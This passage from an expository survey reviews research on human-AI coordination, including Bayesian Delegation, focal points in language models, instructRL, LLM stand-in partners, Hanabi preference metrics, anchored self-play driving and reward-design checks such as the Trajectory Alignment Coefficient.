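In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) use this model in reverse to infer which subtask each cook is working on from the cooks' actions. The designer gives their method, Bayesian Delegation, the list of subtasks and specifies which must come first.

Take a kitchen where two cooks have to squeeze through a narrow gap between counters to make a salad. They must chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on one plate and deliver it, all without talking. Each cook reasons as follows (the probabilities are invented):

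1. It lists who could be doing what. At first the only possible subtasks are chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, which gives four allocations: A takes the tomato and B the lettuce, the reverse, both take the tomato, or both take the lettuce.
2. It gives each allocation a starting probability, which is higher for subtasks that look quick. Say each way of dividing the work gets 30% and each way of sharing a subtask gets 20%.
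3. It watches a timestep. A steps towards the tomato and B towards the lettuce. Suppose a cook takes such a step 60% of the time if that is its subtask and 20% of the time if it isn't. The observed pair of steps then has probability $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ if A has the tomato and B the lettuce, 0.04 under the reverse, and 0.12 if they share either subtask.
4. It multiplies these figures by the starting probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The allocation with A on the tomato and B on the lettuce rises from 30% to 64%. After a second pair of steps like the first, it reaches 86%.
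5. It acts on the most likely allocation. If the cooks have different subtasks, it predicts how its partner would move if everyone else stood still, and plans its own route around that. If they share one, it works out a joint plan and does its own part, which can include passing things across a counter.
6. It resets the starting probabilities whenever someone finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible.

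Each cook applies this reasoning to itself as well as to its partner, using only what both can see, which helps the two reach the same conclusion. In one reported episode, both cooks were at first unsure who would chop the lettuce, and then agreed. Later they could have assembled the salad in three different orders, and both chose to plate the tomato and then add the lettuce.

Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, two cooks using Bayesian Delegation averaged 35 timesteps. Cooks that started with the same probabilities but never updated them averaged 38, and cooks that each took the quickest available subtask averaged 71. With unfamiliar partners, the advantage over similar methods was small. Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 timesteps, and a version that began with all allocations equally likely averaged 48.8, a difference well within the margin of error. All these partners were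 also planners working from the same list of subtasks.

The researchers also showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked what each cook was trying to do. The method's probabilities correlated with people's average answers at 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the version with equal starting probabilities and 0.17 for the cooks that took the quickest subtask. None of these people played with the agent. This is evidence that the method interprets behaviour much as an onlooker does, but not that it would behave as a person does.

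A cook of this kind has one advantage as a test partner over the frozen partners in HSP, which is that it changes its plan when the agent does something unexpected. But it judges subtasks by how quickly the cooks can finish them. Unless the designer added such a preference, it would not keep cooking tomato soup because it prefers tomatoes, or stick to one job because it likes having its own.

### Focal points

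Inference takes time, and sometimes a pair has only one chance to match. Imagine that two people who can't communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they pick the same one. Any number would do, yet people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called options that stand out like this focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) assign each equilibrium $e$ a salience $S(e)$ and define the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest salience.

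Other-play identified the odd lever from the payoffs alone. People also use names, positions and shared culture to coordinate, although none of these affects the reward. A planner cannot predict such preferences, but a language model might have learned them from text.

To find out, Aharon and colleagues used two sets of 14 questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and in Nottingham. Participants received one of three instructions: pick an answer, guess what somebody else would pick, or try to match a partner. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If $n$ players choose among $m$ options, and $n_j$ of them choose option $j$, this is

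$$CI=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Multiplying the probability that two people choose the same option by the number of options, $m$, makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. Random choice then scores about 1. If ten people choose among four options and split 6, 2, 1 and 1, the probability of a match is $32/90$, or 36%, and the adjusted score is 1.4.

The main comparison used seven open models and asked each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When the aim was to match a partner, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the models relied heavily on central options while people used a wider range of cues.

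More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking for the option most salient to people also had little effect, but asking for the most culturally relevant one raised the models' scores to or above the human level in both sets.

The index measures agreement within a group, so a high score doesn't show that the models chose what people chose. Suppose 90% of people pick heads and 90% of models pick tails. Two people match 82% of the time, and so do two models, but a person and a model match only 18% of the time. In general, a person and a model match with probability $\sum_j p_jq_j$, where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of people and models that choose option $j$. A designer needs this figure, which is the equivalent of a cross-play score.

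Another of their experiments did pair models with recorded human choices, taken from university students playing a game in which two players divide disks on a board. If the players agree on who gets a disk, that player earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple cooperative rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. The students' average payoff was 32 points with this model and 19 with its smaller version, so the choice of model matters a good deal even when the cue is as simple as distance.

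### Using a language model to steer learning

If a language model partly captures what people find natural, a designer can use it during training to choose among equally good conventions. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) demonstrates this with a game in which Alice can see whether each of five balls is worth 1 point or −1, and Bob can't. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back with a value of −1.

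A person would expect Bob to take the ball that Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number, since that ball is now worthless. But any consistent code earns the same reward, such as one in which Bob takes ball 4 whenever Alice says "2".

In their method, instructRL, the designer writes an instruction for Bob, such as to select the same number as his partner. The language model receives this instruction and a description of what Alice just said, and gives each of Bob's actions a probability $p_{LM}$. Bob then learns by Q-learning, but chooses the action that maximises

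$$Q(s,a)+\lambda\log p_{LM}(a\mid s).$$

Suppose the model gives "take ball 2" a probability of 0.8 and "take ball 4" a probability of 0.05. With $\lambda=0.25$, the value that Hu and Sadigh used, taking ball 2 gains an advantage of $0.25\log 16\approx0.69$ points. If two codes earn the same reward, the agent therefore chooses the one in which it takes ball 2. It would take ball 4 only if that raised its expected reward by more than 0.69 points. A version for PPO instead penalises the agent for deviating from the model's probabilities, much as Diplodocus was penalised for deviating from human play in Diplomacy.

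The natural code emerged in all ten training runs. The language model couldn't have played the game by itself, because it was too weak to work out when Bob should stop. It only had to favour one convention, and Bob learned the rest from the reward.

Hu and Sadigh then trained Hanabi agents to indicate playable cards with either colour hints or rank hints, depending on the instruction. The agents adopted the intended conventions, and their self-play scores stayed within about 0.2 points of ordinary Q-learning's score of about 24. Ten people each played with an ordinary agent, one instructed agent whose instruction they did not see, and the other instructed agent, whose instruction they read first.

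| Agent | Average score | Games lost through three wrong plays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The instructed agents did better than the ordinary one only when people were told the convention, so the experiment gives no evidence that people found those agents' conventions more natural. It does show, though, that a language model can lead an agent to a convention simple enough to explain in two sentences. That may be the more useful result where a designer can brief people before they start, but it differs from coordinating with a stranger who knows nothing about the agent.

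Researchers have since used language models at other points in training. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) uses a language model to suggest which agents should pay attention to which others, and reports faster learning and better final performance. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a model's reasoning about Overcooked into a decision tree that a person can read. Neither faster learning nor readable rules make a convention more natural to people.

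### Using a language model as a test partner

A language model can also play the part of the person. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tried this with a hunting game on a small grid. Two hunters earn 5 points each if they catch a stag together, or one can catch a hare alone for 1 point. In an earlier study, 30 people with little knowledge of game theory and two expert judges had each decided what to hunt in 15 positions. Justus and Baber gave language models the distances between hunters and animals in the same positions and asked for a one-word answer.

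Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two large models had kappas of 0.60 and 0.58 with the experts, while the ordinary participants had a kappa of only 0.07 with them.

The researchers count this in the models' favour, and it would be an advantage in an adviser, but it is a drawback in a stand-in. If the agent's future partners are ordinary people, a model that plays like an expert will make sensible choices where many of them wouldn't, so testing the agent with that model won't reveal the problems their choices cause.

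Prompts can add variety. Justus and Baber report that telling the models to be risk-averse or risk-seeking shifted their choices and produced a spread similar to that among people. A designer would still have to decide how many cautious and how many bold partners to include, which is the same weighting problem that arises with trained test partners.

*CollabBench* (2026) gives its role-played partners low, medium or high levels of the Big Five personality traits, such as openness, and translates these into habits like hesitating or avoiding conversation. A language model plays these characters in Overcooked and in a game about finding household objects. Overcooked scores were 23% lower with these characters than with ordinary model partners.

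The researchers trained a small language model with these characters, rewarding it both for progress in the game and for being helpful, trustworthy and empathetic. Fifteen people played the household game with it. They finished in significantly fewer steps than with the untrained model and rated it higher. The test doesn't show that the personalities helped, because it included no agent trained without them. People also finished faster with a second agent, trained with the same partners but no reward for being considerate, though they found it efficient but cold. In the simulations, the language model that played the characters also judged how considerate the agents were.

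### Two agents with private goals

A building game provides the clearest example of a language model exposing a problem that self-play hides. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), two partners stack coloured pieces into one structure. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, so neither knows the whole design.

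One kind of agent learned by self-play, and the other was a planner built from language models, with a separate program to reject impossible moves. In its full version, the planner also infers which picture is the partner's goal. For each candidate picture, a language model predicts what a person with that goal would do, and the planner compares the predictions with what the person did. Bayesian Delegation uses the same logic, but it makes its predictions by calculating what a noisy planner would do.

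The researchers ran ten simulated games for each pairing, each limited to 15 steps. Five graduate students then each played with a robot under three controllers: the learned agent, the full planner and a simpler planner that doesn't infer goals.

| Pairing | Completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two learned agents | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Language-model planner and learned agent | 0 of 10 | 15 (the limit) |
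| Two language-model planners | 6 of 10 | 12 |
| Person and learned agent | 1 of 5 | 10.2, including abandoned games |
| Person and simpler planner | 5 of 5 | 6.4 |
| Person and full planner | 5 of 5 | 5.2 |

Ten games are enough to show that the partner matters. If the true success rate of the learned agent with the planner were above 26%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be below 5%. A more serious limit is that the learned agents were a single pair that had trained together, so the ten games don't show whether other pairs would behave the same way.

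The learned agents may have developed a private convention, which would explain why they finished in five steps together but never finished with the planner. But the planner may also have created structures that the learned agent had never seen in training and couldn't handle. The planner was also not very good at the game, since two copies of it failed four times in ten. Cross-play between learned agents from separate training runs would help separate these explanations. If those agents also failed with one another, the planner's weakness couldn't be the reason. Training them from a wider range of starting structures, as Gessler and colleagues did in Overcooked, would then show how much of the failure came from unfamiliar states.

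The learned agents did much better than the planners when each was paired with its own kind, but the planners did better with people. Four of the five participants gave up on the learned agent out of frustration. A designer who had seen only the results of pairing learned agents with planners would have been correctly warned that the learned agents might do poorly with people.

The same stand-in would have underestimated how well the planners work with people, since they failed 40% of the time with each other but never with a person. People probably made up for some of the planner's mistakes. They could also talk to it, whereas the learned agent could not process what they said, so some of the frustration may have had causes other than conventions. With five participants, all graduate students, the agreement between simulation and reality could also be luck.

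### Models that disagree about what is natural

If a language model can show which convention people would find natural, different models should at least agree with one another. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that they often don't. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off. A correct guess by Bob earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself.

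If the players haven't agreed on a code, Bob will misread the light half the time, so the average score will be zero. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so it is the better choice. But Gemini 3 Pro took a lit light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model wrote in its reasoning that its own code was the usual or natural one.

When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it should have been able to rely on shared habits. It removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of about 75%, and always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two much smaller models made the safe choice in the original game. In other models, more reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

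The language of the instructions can matter too. Models that wrote whole strategies as computer code often matched the animals to the signals in alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German, so the same rule can give each animal the opposite signal.

Language models did better when the words were informative. In Hint-Guess, a game about interpreting a partner's hints, models that chose their moves one at a time matched the scores of people in an earlier study and used the same strategies. Hayler and colleagues still saw occasional failures they considered unlikely between people.

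A designer who uses one language model as the test partner is therefore testing for compatibility with that model's particular conventions, much as agents trained by self-play learn conventions that depend on the random seed. Using several models from different developers is an easy precaution. If the models give different answers about what is natural, people may have no shared expectation either, though matching answers may only reflect similar training text.

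### Models that don't react as people do

People also change their behaviour with the situation, and a stand-in should change in the same way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of a game in which cooperating helps the pair but a player scores higher by betraying a cooperative partner. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners changed.

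None of the models showed a comparable drop. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma's rate fell slightly, from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Averaged over the two conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people 42%. Someone comparing only these averages would have judged Phi a good imitation of people, although its cooperation rose when theirs fell.

This evidence is also limited, because the models were far smaller than the leading ones and the changing partners in the simulation were all one kind of agent with no memory. A cooking game lacks the temptation that drives people's behaviour here, since neither cook gains by betraying the other. But a cook still has to judge whether adapting to a partner is worthwhile, and people may well put more effort into that when they expect to keep the partner.

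### What would validate a stand-in?

Researchers have to compare a model that stands in for people with actual people, if only in other tasks. Many still avoid the problem by cloning human play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for instance, tests its agents with clones made from Carroll and colleagues' recordings. Cloning is not possible for a new kitchen, because there are no recordings of people playing in it.

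In a fair comparison, researchers would finalize the stand-in and its prompts before looking at the human results. They would also use games that can't be in the language model's training text, since that text may include the answers to well-known coordination puzzles.

A comparison between a model and people has to cover how often people make each choice and how consistently each person sticks to theirs. Predicting the most common choice isn't enough. Suppose 70% of people use the top pot and 30% use the bottom one. A model that always uses the top pot matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people match each other only 58% of the time. The model scores higher than a real person would, but an agent tested with it would never encounter a partner who uses the bottom pot.

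Researchers comparing the stand-in with people should also change the conditions and check whether both respond the same way. For example, they could replace a patient partner with an impatient one or block the usual route. The agent is supposed to adapt, so a stand-in that matches people only under fixed conditions is a poor test of it.

A designer most needs to check whether the stand-in identifies the same good and bad agents as people do. A stand-in can play slightly better than people, or make fewer mistakes, and still pass. In the building game, the language-model planner would have passed this check for the learned agent but underrated language-model planners like itself. Repeating the comparison with a dozen agents from separate training runs, and with people who aren't all graduate students, would show whether the success with the learned agent was luck.

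## Do these checks predict how people fare, and how much human data is needed?

Cross-play, unit tests and simulated partners are easy to run, but they are useful only if agents that do well on them also do well with people. A handful of methods ranked in nearly the same order with ZSC-Eval's generated partners as with people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* compares a wider range of measurements with people's opinions of AI teammates in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, with less encouraging results.

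### Ten measurements and 241 people

The researchers collected published Hanabi agents and had every pair play 125 games. From these games they calculated ten measurements for each agent, none of which requires a person. They then chose eight agents with widely differing measurements to play with people:

- RandomBot makes random legal moves.
- SmartBot and HolmesBot follow hand-written rules.
- One agent learned by other-play, and another by Any-Play, a method similar to Fictitious Co-Play.
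- Three agents learned by off-belief learning. The first of these takes hints almost literally, and the later ones learn on the assumption that their partner plays like an earlier version.

Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game in each set was for practice. After each set, participants rated how much they agreed with six statements, such as that they trusted the agent or that it understood their intentions. The sum of these answers is the teamwork rating, which goes up to 35. The table shows how strongly each measurement correlated with this rating.

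| Measurement | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents from other runs of the same method | – | 0.23 |
| Score with agents from other methods | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Variety of moves | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Variety of moves and responses | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Coupling between one player's move and the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
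| Using the same move for the same situation, whatever the context | −0.03* | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| For comparison: score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |

An asterisk marks a correlation that was not statistically significant. The correlations across all eight agents largely reflect people's dislike of a partner who plays at random. For a designer choosing between competent agents, the last column is more relevant, and no correlation there exceeds 0.33.

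The score with agents from other methods, a broad form of cross-play, predicted almost nothing once RandomBot was removed. The other-play and Any-Play agents scored highest on this test, at about 16 points, but people gave them low ratings. The off-belief agents scored between 12.5 and 15, but they received some of the highest ratings and scored more with people than the other-play and Any-Play agents did. The test was therefore misleading about both performance and preference. The researchers note that this score depends on which agents are in the pool, and that another pool might have predicted better.

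Coupling had the strongest correlation, but the researchers fitted it with an upside-down parabola, with the best ratings at moderate coupling. Coupling was 0.02 for RandomBot, 0.16 to 0.33 for the off-belief agents, and 0.44 for the unpopular Any-Play agent. Urgun and Gungor treated higher coupling as better coordination, and this pattern supports the earlier doubt about doing so. But a parabola can fit a few agents more easily than a line can, and the researchers expect the best level of coupling to vary by task.

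Obvious blunders seem to matter a great deal. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. The researchers also estimate that each additional percentage point in the rate of discarding playable cards goes with a rating 9 points lower. However, this estimate holds only over a very narrow range. The seven competent agents made this mistake in only 0% to 0.5% of their moves. RandomBot made it in 4.1%, which would imply a rating drop of 37 points on a 35-point scale.

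### What is a correlation of 0.4 worth?

A correlation of 0.4 means that a measurement accounts for $0.4^2=0.16$, or 16%, of the variance in ratings. Suppose a designer picks two agents at random and one person rates each. If measurements and ratings follow a normal distribution, the agent with the higher measurement gets the higher rating with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin 0.4}{\pi}\approx 0.63.$$

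A coin toss would be right half the time. At a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 56%.

A designer usually cares more about an agent's average rating than about one person's rating, and the measurements may predict the average better. Each agent has only one value for each measurement, so a measurement can't explain why two people rate the same agent differently. Suppose differences between agents account for 25% of the variance in ratings, and differences between people and games account for the rest. A measurement that explains 16% of the total variance then explains $16/25=64\%$ of the variance in the agents' averages, a correlation of 0.8. The published correlations don't separate the two kinds of variance, so they could understate how well the measurements rank agents.

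The evidence about agents, however, is weaker than 241 participants would suggest, because without RandomBot there are only seven agents, three of them from the same method. With seven independent points, a correlation between a measurement and the average rating would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The reported significance tests use hundreds of individual ratings, so they show that the pattern among these agents is probably not due to chance variation between participants. They are much weaker evidence that the pattern would hold for an eighth agent.

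Some measurements from games between agents predicted ratings better than the score the person achieved with the agent. This comparison is uneven because each person's score comes from a few games and depends partly on the luck of the deal, while the measurements between agents average over many games. Once RandomBot was excluded, an agent's score with itself predicted ratings slightly less well than the person's score did.

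The researchers conclude that there is unlikely to be a general-purpose reward for training agents that people like. Hanabi rules out conversation, gestures and most other influences on people's opinions, so if no measurement strongly predicts those opinions there, one is unlikely to do so across less restricted tasks. That seems right for any single measurement in this list, but a combination might predict better. The researchers couldn't reliably estimate a combination's effect because the measurements were too closely related.

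They also suggest using the correlations to help set weights in a training reward. This is riskier than using them to choose among finished agents, because training can raise a measurement in ways that didn't occur in the sample. Variety of moves correlated positively with ratings among the seven competent agents, but RandomBot had the most varied moves and the lowest ratings.

For an important choice between two agents, asking people directly may not be very expensive. If the agents' average ratings differ by half a standard deviation, a study with about 63 people per agent has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

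### Score and preference can come apart

An earlier study by Siu, Peña and others (2021), *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared SmartBot with an other-play agent. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a higher score didn't bring a higher rating in that study, and people reacted strongly to moves that seemed irrational. The 2021 study left open whether people could prefer a learned agent to one with hand-written rules, but the ratings of the off-belief agents show that they can.

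In the kitchen game, too, scores did not fully reflect people's preferences, as participants in the Behavior Shaping studies valued control over their partner even when the score was the same. The interdependence study found that a team can also score well in Counter Circuit with little cooperation.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied what shapes people's preferences. In their game, Coins, two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair's total score is highest when each player takes only coins of their own colour.

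The researchers trained selfish agents, whose reward depended only on their own points, and prosocial agents, whose reward also depended on the other player's points. They then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions with random ones. People played with these agents and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent they seemed.

In two studies, participants met all four agents and said which of two they preferred. In the third, each person met one agent and chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The table shows how well different kinds of information accounted for these choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row uses a slightly different scale.

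| Study | People | Person's score | Which agent it was | Perceived warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 101 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Stated preference, no negative points | 99 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Choice of partner | 301 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

People's impressions of the agents were the best guide to their preferences in all three studies, and warmth mattered most. People preferred agents they found warmer. Agents they found more competent were slightly less popular in the first two studies, probably because a competent selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. In the third study, competence made no clear difference.

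The agent-identity column also gives a rough limit on how well checks without people can predict individual preferences. Such a check assigns each agent one fixed value, so it can't fit those preferences better than the agent's identity does. Some of the remaining variation arises because people react differently to the same agent, and measuring that requires data from people.

Part of the advantage of impressions is unsurprising, because someone who likes an agent will probably also call it warm. Coins also lets one player profit at the other's expense, which cooks can do only when subgoal points go to whoever earns them. People found the prosocial agents in Coins much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents' rewards produced the difference between them. McKee and colleagues therefore show that a designer can influence how people see an agent by choosing how much weight its reward gives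 to its partner's reward.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

If measurements without people are unreliable, researchers can collect a little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how much a driving agent needs. Drivers have their own destinations but must follow shared conventions. An agent trained only to reach its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse.

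Their method has two stages. A neural network first learns to imitate human drivers from a small set of recordings, and the researchers then freeze it. This network is the anchor, $\tau$. A new policy $\pi$ then learns to drive by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The algorithm minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_o\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big],$$

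where $o$ is what the driver observes and $\lambda=0.075$. The second term grows when the policy rarely does something the anchor often does. If the anchor brakes half the time in some situation and the policy brakes 1% of the time, the divergence is about 1.6. If both brake half the time, and otherwise do the same thing, it is zero.

Diplodocus used a similar penalty in Diplomacy, but with the order of the two policies reversed in the divergence. Here the driving policy trains for 20 billion timesteps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

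In the main test, the agent drove one car in each of 10,000 recorded traffic scenes not used in training, while every other road user repeated their recorded movements. The researchers counted collisions and estimated which were the agent's fault, since a recorded car may drive into it from behind. The overall score is the proportion of scenes in which the agent reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

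| Training | Human driving imitated | Overall score | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 0.967 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 0.941 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.973 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 0.379 | 12.5% | 16.8% |
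| Imitation | 52 days | 0.654 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, and another 29.5 hours did not reduce them further. But the overall score hardly changed, because the agent left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, the score was worse than with none.

The anchor from 30 minutes of data scored only 0.371 by itself, so the agent learned most of its skill from self-play. The human data mainly changed its style. Ordinary self-play agents finished in 38 timesteps on average, while anchored agents took 64 and kept more distance from other cars. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

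The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the human data. The researchers took road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded nine-second scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. When they trained an anchored agent on only ten of these scenes, it caused collisions in 14% of test scenes. A designer without recordings would have to invent thousands of realistic situations.

The advantage over imitation also depends on the scenes. In 200 especially difficult ones, the agent with 30 minutes of data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.6%, about the same as the 2.7% of the best imitation agent, which learned from 52 days of driving. Ordinary self-play had a rate of 4.9%.

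No person drove alongside any of these agents. Recorded drivers can't brake for the agent, become confused by it or learn what to expect. Agents trained with recorded drivers had even lower at-fault collision rates with the recordings (0.2% to 0.3%), but did worse than the self-play agents when driving with copies of themselves. An agent can therefore achieve a low collision rate with recordings by learning to work around drivers who never respond.

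Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the agents in the difficult scenes with simple rule-based drivers, which respond in a limited way by keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The at-fault collision rate was 2.8% with 30 minutes of human data and 3.8% without, but the overall scores were almost identical.

The result is good evidence that a little data can move self-play towards human conventions, but it doesn't show that half an hour is enough in general. Traffic conventions are widespread, and the training and test recordings come from the same dataset. People in a kitchen may differ more from one another than drivers do. Still, in Overcooked, a few recorded games were enough for Carroll and colleagues to train agents that did better with real people than self-play agents did.

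### Checking the reward against a ranking

Recordings show how people act, but a designer may also want to know whether the reward describes what people want. Designers usually check this by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and train another. This is slow, and it can produce a reward that works with only one learning algorithm. In a 2023 study by Booth and others, practitioners struggled to set as few as four weights, even in a very small simulated world.

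Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that doesn't require training an agent on each new reward. A person ranks several trajectories, which are records of what happened in a game. The designer calculates the total reward for each one and compares the two rankings using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

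Here $P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In the earlier example of two cooks and an onion bonus, suppose a person watches the four possible games and ranks them by the number of soups. The table shows cook A's total reward for different bonuses $b$.

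| Cook A / cook B | Soups | $b=0$ | $b=3$ | $b=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes / waits | 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| carries / carries | 5 | 100 | 127 | 136 |
| passes / carries | 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| carries / waits | 2 | 40 | 58 | 64 |
| **Coefficient** | | **1** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

Four games make six pairs. At $b=3$, cook A's reward reverses the order of the top two games, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6=0.67$. At $b=4$, it also reverses the bottom two, which gives $(4-2)/6=0.33$. Cook B's coefficient is 1 at all three values. The designer therefore has to check each agent's reward separately, or the problem with cook A's bonus could go unnoticed.

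A potential-based bonus wouldn't change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues use the cancellation described earlier to prove this for tasks that never end, provided that the trajectories in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the coefficient unchanged.

The result depends on which games the person ranks. Ordinary games wouldn't expose a bonus that leads to endless handovers, because nobody plays that way until an agent has learned to exploit the bonus. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different behaviours, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, 12 trajectories gave results close to those from 1,200, though a task with two cooks in a kitchen may need more.

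A coefficient of 1 doesn't show that the agent will be a good partner. The check can detect a reward that favors the wrong behavior, but it can't show which of several equally good conventions to use.

### Does the check help designers?

In the first user study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The ranking supposedly came from an expert, but the researchers had generated it from the task's own score. The study therefore shows that designers can use a reliable ranking, but it doesn't show whether people can supply one.

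In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task using a person's rankings. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and chose the better landing in each. Another 11 practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights. All 11 could see the total reward for both clips in each pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

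Agents trained with the final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The difference was just significant ($p=0.042$), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Designers who saw the coefficient did only slightly less work, changing the weights 44 times on average compared with 50 for the others.

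A program can take over this adjustment. Soft-TAC, from the same paper, trains a reward function to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. For each pair of clips, it compares their total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$ through

$$y\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the result responds to the difference. The result always lies between −1 and 1, so one mistaken judgement can't dominate the training. Muslimani and colleagues report that rewards learned this way did as well as or better than those from the standard method on three simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander.

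### Choosing the terms before the weights

If a reward function omits an objective people care about, good weights on the others can't make up for it. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) therefore have the designer start by listing the task's objectives and repeatedly asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic, for example, matters because it saves time. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip time in seconds.

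Next, the designer draws a graph of which measurements affect which others and assigns each a cost. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the lowest-cost selection that covers everything the designer needs. This avoids rewarding the same thing twice, but it may replace an outcome with its causes. Suppose the graph lists potting onions and fetching dishes as the only causes of deliveries, and both have lower costs than deliveries. The algorithm would then select these two steps and leave out the delivery, which repeats the mistake of treating means as ends. The designer can prevent this by requiring the reward to include the final outcome.

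The last step finds the weights by asking a person to compare imaginary results. Suppose the reward adds $w_s$ for each soup and subtracts $w_c$ for each collision between the cooks. If the person prefers four soups with two collisions to five soups with ten, then

$$4w_s-2w_c>5w_s-10w_c,\quad\text{so}\quad w_c>w_s/8.$$

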